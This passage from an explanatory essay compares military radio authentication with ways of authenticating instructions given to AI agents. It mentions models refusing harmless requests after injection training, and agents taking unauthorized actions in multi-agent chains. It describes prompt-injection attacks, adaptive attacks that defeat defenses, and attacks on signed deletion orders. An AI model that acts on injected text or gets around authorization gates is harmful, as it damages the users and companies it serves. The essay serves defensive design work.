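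In the 2025 version, tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages had no authority unless someone higher up delegated it. Under this rule, if the invoice assistant opens an email that reads "the director has approved this", it should treat the email as a claim about the director rather than an order.

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. One addition is that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking it indirectly. For example, an agent that is not allowed to make a payment should not ask another agent to make it.

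Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*. The January 2026 version tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and skeptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it could not have given itself, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible.

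This is also the right way to treat an order relayed over a radio net. If A192 tells H795 that the company commander wants H795 to move, H795 knows only what A192 claims. A192 may be mistaken, or may have heard someone impersonating the commander.

Long chains of agents give such errors more chances to occur. *MasDrift* (2026) describes tests in which a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, led a group of agents that carried out its plans. When the other agents also ran on Sol, 0.6 percent of actions were unauthorized. When they ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the figure rose to 12.5 percent, because the limits on what the user had authorized were lost in the handover. Comparing each action with the user's original request reduced unauthorized actions considerably and blocked at most 3.5 percent of the actions the task required. In Tay Ninh, Henchman likewise checked the "Australian's" story independently.

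A model may not follow these rules every time. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) repeats this caution for the October version. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behavior might not always match its constitution. Even a model that follows the rules perfectly cannot find out by itself who typed a message. It can only doubt the sender's claim about who they are, or look for evidence elsewhere.

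### Does a request to stop need proof?

Anthropic also tells Claude to scrutinize requests that unlock a behavior more than requests to be more careful. This is reasonable in everyday use. The invoice assistant can follow an unverified message telling it to stop swearing, since it would do that for anyone, but it should check who sent a message telling it to pay without a second approval.

The man who posed as a district chief and stopped the airstrike in Ninh Thuan with a warning is a good test of this rule, because he asked only for caution. A rule that applied less scrutiny to such requests would have helped him.

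An attacker could exploit an AI agent in the same way. An intruder has the most to gain from stopping an agent that watches a company's network for intruders. An agent that is moving customer records may do damage if it stops after deleting the old copies and before saving the new ones. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board evidently also considers stopping risky, since it requires a control station to authenticate both an order for radio silence and the order that lifts it.

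The best argument against requiring a password to stop a model is that stopping wrongly often does less harm than continuing wrongly, and that the password check can fail in an emergency. A supervisor who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may not have the code at hand, or the model may reject the correct code. If a model wrongly rejected 15 percent of correct passwords, it would ignore about one genuine emergency stop in seven. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new Spec has a section asking models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and a model that argued over a password would do this badly.

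The earlier airstrike calculation assigned a harm of 1 to leaving an enemy position alone and 10 to bombing friendly troops. Suppose a short pause to check adds a harm of 0.05, and the check always gives the right answer. The table shows the expected harm from each response to an unproven warning.

| Chance that the warning is genuine | Ignore it | Cancel the strike | Pause and check |
|---|---|---|---|
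| 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Pausing is by far the best response to a warning that has a reasonable chance of being true. Ignoring warnings is better only when fewer than one in 200 are genuine. An attacker who can send unlimited false warnings could bring the share that low, and 20 needless pauses would do as much harm as canceling the strike once. The agent's software should therefore limit how often one person can pause it without proof.

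These numbers depend on the task. If a network guard pauses for even a minute, an intruder may have enough time to get in, so the developer would do better to require proof for a pause or have a second guard take over during it. Paying an invoice an hour late usually does little harm, so the company could let any employee pause a payment for an hour but require a manager's proof to cancel it or release it early.

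## Checking instructions in software before an AI acts

If a manager answers the challenge "Charlie X-ray" with the correct reply, "India", a program can establish that he holds the sheet. It can't confirm which invoice he wants the assistant to pay, because the reply would be the same for any invoice. Developers have tried two ways of protecting the instruction itself. One is to mark trusted text and train or tell the model to obey only that text. The other is to let the model request any action, and have software outside the model block dangerous actions that nobody has authorized.

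Marking text works only if the software can prove where the text came from and the model then acts on the marks. Cryptography can prove the source almost perfectly, but getting the model to act on the marks is much harder. Most experiments on marked text measure whether it does.

### Marking the text a model may obey

Suo's *Signed-Prompt* (2024) is an early, very simple version. When a user asks an assistant to delete a file, software changes "delete" to the invented word "toeowx" before the model reads the request. The model outputs the real deletion command only for "toeowx". If an email in the same context contains "delete", the model outputs an error command instead.

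Suo built one version by writing instructions for ChatGPT-4 and another by retraining a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither version produced the deletion command in response to the attackers' requests. ChatGPT-4 followed every signed request, while ChatGLM-6B followed 73 to 100 percent of them, depending on how users phrased them.

The attackers in this test did not know the word or try to learn it. Despite the method's name, "toeowx" is a codeword rather than a signature. Like a daily password on the radio, it stays the same for every request, so anyone who sees it once can use it. The model must also be able to recognize the word, so an attacker may be able to extract it from the model.

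*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key to calculate a new set of unpredictable labels for every request. The software puts one label around the user's instruction and another around outside text, such as a web page. The model then answers every instruction it finds, including an attacker's, but has to put its answer to the user inside one label and any other answer inside a different one. A simple program extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest.

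Checking instructions in software avoids relying on the model to ignore an instruction, which is where many defenses fail. The defense cut the success rate of known attacks from between 30 and 87 percent to at most 2 percent against GPT-3.5, and from between 51 and 98 percent to at most 10 percent against Llama 3, a small open model.

The researchers then wrote attacks for someone who knows how the method works but not the current labels. In these attacks, the attacker tells the model to put his answer in the section reserved for the user. They never worked on GPT-3.5, but they succeeded 26 to 34 percent of the time on Llama 3. The attacker did not need to know the label because the model wrote it for him, much as a genuine station can supply the reply for an impostor who has no table. In a separate test with agents that used tools, no attack succeeded on either model.

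The defense also made ordinary answers worse. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average rating fell from 8.3 to 6.7 out of 10 for Llama 3, and from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI put the distinction into the model's training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's messages above the user's, and the user's above text from tools. If a user asked a car sales assistant to speak Spanish, the training examples showed the model complying, because the request did not conflict with the developer's instructions. When a request did conflict, the examples usually showed the answer the model would have given without seeing the request.

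The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent for kinds of attack that were not in the examples. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

More recent work has added more levels of trust and harder training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against another model that repeatedly sent it messages and revised them based on which ones worked. An ordinary program scored the answers, for example by checking whether a reply contained a forbidden PIN. On a fixed set of prompt injections, the share that GPT-5-Mini resisted rose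 from 44 to 100 percent.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the training and 11.7 percent after it. When the retrained model also checked its own answers for violations, the attackers succeeded on 7.1 percent.

An impostor with three guesses against PELE has about the same chance of success as the human attackers had against the retrained model without this extra check. But a lucky guess at PELE doesn't help with the next challenge, whereas a message that gets past a model may work again, including on other people's assistants. The human attackers also made an average of 52 attempts per task, far more than any radio operator would allow. When the researchers trained another model to attack the retrained one, the attacking model's success rate kept climbing.

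*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links training of this kind to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by including harmless tasks that looked forbidden, such as repeating a password that the instructions described as not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95 to 83 percent.

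### What a real signature adds

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) used real digital signatures. The signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot create one. Peh's software wraps each piece of the context in a "fence" that states its source and whether to trust it, then signs the fence and text together. A separate program, not the model, checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one is wrong. The model's instructions tell it to treat text in untrusted fences as data.

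Peh asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews, some of which contained a fake system note with an instruction to give a rating of 100. The note worked in 260 of 300 attempts without fences and in none of 300 with them. In a separate test, a review contained a forged fence marked as trusted, and the checking program rejected it.

Zero successes in 300 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 percent, and these attempts were not very independent, because they all used much the same trick and nobody adapted it. Peh also gave the protected models both the fences and an instruction to distrust reviews, while the unprotected models received neither, so the same instruction with plain, unsigned labels might have worked just as well. The signatures certainly stopped the forged fence, which Peh tried once.

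Adaptive attackers have beaten similar methods that use unsigned marks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Spotlighting, which marks outside text with special symbols and tells the model not to obey instructions in it, and Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Against each defense, a search program kept revising an attack until it worked. The table compares the results with those for FATH and GPT-5-Mini.

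| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of attackers who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| FATH on GPT-3.5 | 0–2% | 0% |
| FATH on Llama 3 | 0–10% | 26–34% |
| Spotlighting | about 1% | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Retrained GPT-5-Mini | 0% | 12% of tasks |

The tests differ too much to rank the defenses, and far less effort went into attacking FATH than into the search program's attacks. The gap between the columns is also sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent. Still, there is little evidence that a defense works if it has faced only fixed attacks, as Prompt Fencing has.

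Better signatures would not have stopped most of these attacks, because an attacker's text can have a valid signature and a correct "untrusted" label and still cause the model to act on it.

Wrong labels are a separate danger. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text with a privileged label more influence over the model, so the surrounding software has to label text correctly. If an application copies a customer's email into the system prompt and signs the result, the signature is valid, but the email gains authority it should not have.

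### An order to delete a customer database

Software outside the model can block an action even after an attacker has persuaded the model to attempt it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a program that compares every action an agent attempts with a written policy. Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty for getting past it. Under a permissive policy, attackers persuaded the model to do what they wanted 74.6 percent of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The model was probably just as easy to persuade under the restrictive policy, but the program blocked the actions the attackers wanted.

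A policy that blocked every action would also score zero, so a useful system must let genuine orders through. In an invented example, a company's operations director wants the agent that maintains its databases to delete an old archive of customer records. She signs this order.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Signed by | Operations director, key D7 |
| Addressed to | Maintenance agent |
| Action | Delete database |
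| Target | Database 4471 |
| Single-use number | 80316625 |
| Expiry time | 15:10 today |

The agent takes the order to a gate, a conventional program that controls the database. The gate allows the deletion only if every condition holds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{allow} = {} & \text{signature valid} \land \text{key not revoked} \land \text{signer may order this action} \\
& \land \text{request matches order} \land \text{number unused} \land \text{time} < \text{expiry}
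\end{aligned}
$$

The gate has to record the number as used before it starts deleting. If it did so afterward, two copies of the order that arrived together could both pass. But if the deletion fails halfway, the director has to sign a new order.

The agent must not have the database password, because an attacker could then persuade it to bypass the gate. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps such secrets off the agent's machine and authenticates each message from a human user. The gate also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. An agent that cannot delete a database might empty it one record at a time, or change a setting so that records expire immediately.

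### Five attacks on the order

The attacker's aim is to destroy database 4470, which holds the company's current customers. The table shows how he fares.

| Attack | What he does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Hides text in a support request saying that the director wants 4470 deleted | Fails, because the agent has no signed order to show the gate |
| Replay | Submits the genuine order for 4471 again after the company has restored the archive from a backup | Fails, because the number is used and the order soon expires |
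| Stolen key | Signs his own order for 4470 with the director's key | Succeeds until the company revokes the key |
| Relayed approval | Gets the director to approve his request while she thinks she is approving her own | Succeeds if her screen does not show the target, or she does not read it |
| Altered target | Changes 4471 to 4470 in the signed order | Fails, because the signature no longer matches |

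The result for the forged order is the strongest, with a guarantee that no experiment with marked text can match. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) proves for a similar design that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorized action past the gate, as long as the underlying cryptography is sound. The proof holds even if the attacker can make the model request anything.

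A replay could still succeed if the company ran two gates that kept separate records. The gate with no record of the number would accept it, just as H795 accepted a code that the other stations had crossed out. The expiry time would leave the attacker only a few minutes to try this.

Expiry does not help against a stolen key, because the thief writes the expiry time himself. The company could require a second signature from someone else for deletions, so that the thief would have to steal two keys. It also has to make the gate check the current list of revoked keys at the moment of deletion. A gate that downloads the list once a day could accept the thief's instructions for up to 24 hours after the key is revoked.

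The relayed approval resembles the trick that sent H795 to the road junction. The attacker waits until the director has asked for the archive to be deleted and is expecting an approval request, then sends her one for 4470. If her screen shows only "Approve deletion?", she will probably agree. The agent must not write the description on that screen, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it call 4470 "the old archive". If the attacker relays her genuine order to the gate unchanged, the only result is what she signed for.

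An attacker can also leave the order alone and change what it refers to. Suppose the order says "the customer archive" instead of 4471, and a settings file specifies which database that is. If he edits the file to point to the current customer database, the gate deletes that database because the order's signature is still valid. Identifying each database by a permanent number that the company never reuses prevents this version of the attack. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that proving who an agent is, which request someone authorized, and what the computer ran are separate problems, and that securing all three together is still an open problem.

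### How the order compares with radio practice

Most of the order's features have a counterpart on a radio net.

| Feature | Radio practice it resembles | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed order | Transmission authentication | The signature depends on the exact words, and the gate can check it without being able to forge one |
| Named action | A codeword such as TOWER | Nobody has to foresee the order and distribute a word for it |
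| Single-use number | Crossing out a one-time code | One gate can keep a single record, while every station has to keep its own |
| Expiry time | Cryptoperiod | Each order has its own time limit, and the key outlasts it |
| Revocable key | Emergency supersession | The company can cancel one person's key without replacing everyone else's |

Software can also check every message, whereas radio operators had to be selective. Peh's software needed about two milliseconds to sign and check a request. An eavesdropper who collects thousands of signatures still cannot feasibly forge a new one.

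Requiring a person to approve each order brings back TRITON's old problem of people skipping the check. If the director receives 40 requests a day and reads only one in five, an attacker's request will get through about 80 percent of the time, no matter how strong the signature is.

The radio tables were meant to catch impostors posing as friendly stations, but an AI agent can also be misled by a hostile document that its genuine user gives it. Suppose the director asks the agent to tidy up the company's storage by following a supplier's guide, and someone has added a line to the guide that lists 4470 as obsolete. The agent drafts an order to delete 4470, and the director signs it because she trusts the draft. The person, the key and the order are all genuine. The nearest radio parallel is a commander who gives a properly authenticated order because a false report has deceived him.

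*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) tries to deal with this by checking whether the user's current request justifies each action. Its software turns the request into a set of permissions that can only narrow those the agent already has, and a vague request cannot authorize immediate action. Under such a rule, "tidy up our storage" should not be enough to delete 4470. This depends on the software interpreting the request correctly, which is harder than checking a signature.

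*Beyond OAuth* (2026) instead describes software that compares each action's details with rules for the current task. If no rule fits, the software explains why and asks the user. This would catch the deletion of 4470 if the rules covered only 4471, but a busy director would again make the final decision.

### Standards and systems in use

Signed authorizations for agents are furthest along in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says standardization will continue within the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. AP2 calls a signed authorization a mandate.

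The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, addresses several of the attacks on the database order. If the user is present, she sees the finished purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that conventional software must control, and signs it there. Her signature covers a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, and this short fingerprint changes if anyone alters the items or the price. All checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

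UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a companion protocol for online shopping, requires the mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. It also prescribes one standard way of writing the data. Without a standard, two programs could write the same purchase differently and get signatures that do not match.

A user who will be absent can instead sign a set of limits, such as allowing the agent to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. This open mandate names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it with a different key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the job.

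AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, to prevent it from making several purchases on one authorization. The agent itself has to follow this rule, and an attacker may control the agent. If the agent takes the same mandate to five shops, each shop sees it for the first time, like five stations with separate lists of used codes. The company that supplies the payment details can more easily notice the reuse, because all five payments may pass through it.

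General-purpose agents have less to rely on when checking instructions. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which uses OAuth, a standard way of giving a program access to an account. *Mandato* (2026) reports that MCP leaves any further authorization rules to implementers by design. In the database example, OAuth could show that the agent may use the database, but not that anyone ordered it to delete 4471 today. *Mandato* proposes signed mandates to fill this gap, and traces the idea to older systems such as macaroons, access tokens with conditions attached.

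AI companies already use signatures to protect what a model wrote, but these signatures don't verify who gave the model its instructions. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that when a developer sends it back, Anthropic's servers can verify that Claude produced it. Google does something similar for Gemini 3 and includes the model's tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro's interface rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

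There does not yet seem to be a general standard for signing those instructions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February draft from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public such basic questions as how organizations should issue and revoke agents' keys and how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk in November.

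### Cost, stolen keys and broad permissions

Neither approach takes much computing time. Signing and checking added 0.043 percent to the running time in Peh's tests, and Uchibeke's policy check typically took 53 milliseconds. The human work is a much larger burden. Wang and colleagues had to write different instructions for each application. A company with a gate has to list the dangerous actions, decide who may order each one, and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool. That effort is hard to justify for an assistant that only suggests wording for emails, but it is small compared with the harm of losing a customer database.

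Key custody is a more serious problem, because Peh's guarantees assume that attackers cannot reach the signing keys or the program that checks signatures. He recommends separate keys for different levels of trust, a form of compartmentation, and replacing routinely used keys every 30 to 90 days. By the earlier calculation for lost tables, a thief who steals a 90-day key unnoticed can use it for 45 days on average, compared with three hours for a six-hour DRYAD sheet. Companies could replace keys much more often, since they do not have to print them or send them by courier.

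A company can also keep a key in a hardware device that never releases it. This prevents copying, but a thief who controls the director's computer may still be able to make the device sign a fraudulent order.

Broad permissions are probably the hardest problem, because people have good reasons to grant them. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. A director tired of approving deletions might sign a standing order to delete any database unused for 90 days. An attacker who can edit the usage log could then make database 4470 look idle, and the gate would delete it under a valid order.

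A safer standing order would let the agent take an idle database offline, so that the company could restore it if someone complained. The agent would still need a new order to delete the database permanently, and that order would have to name the database and come from someone who has checked what it contains.
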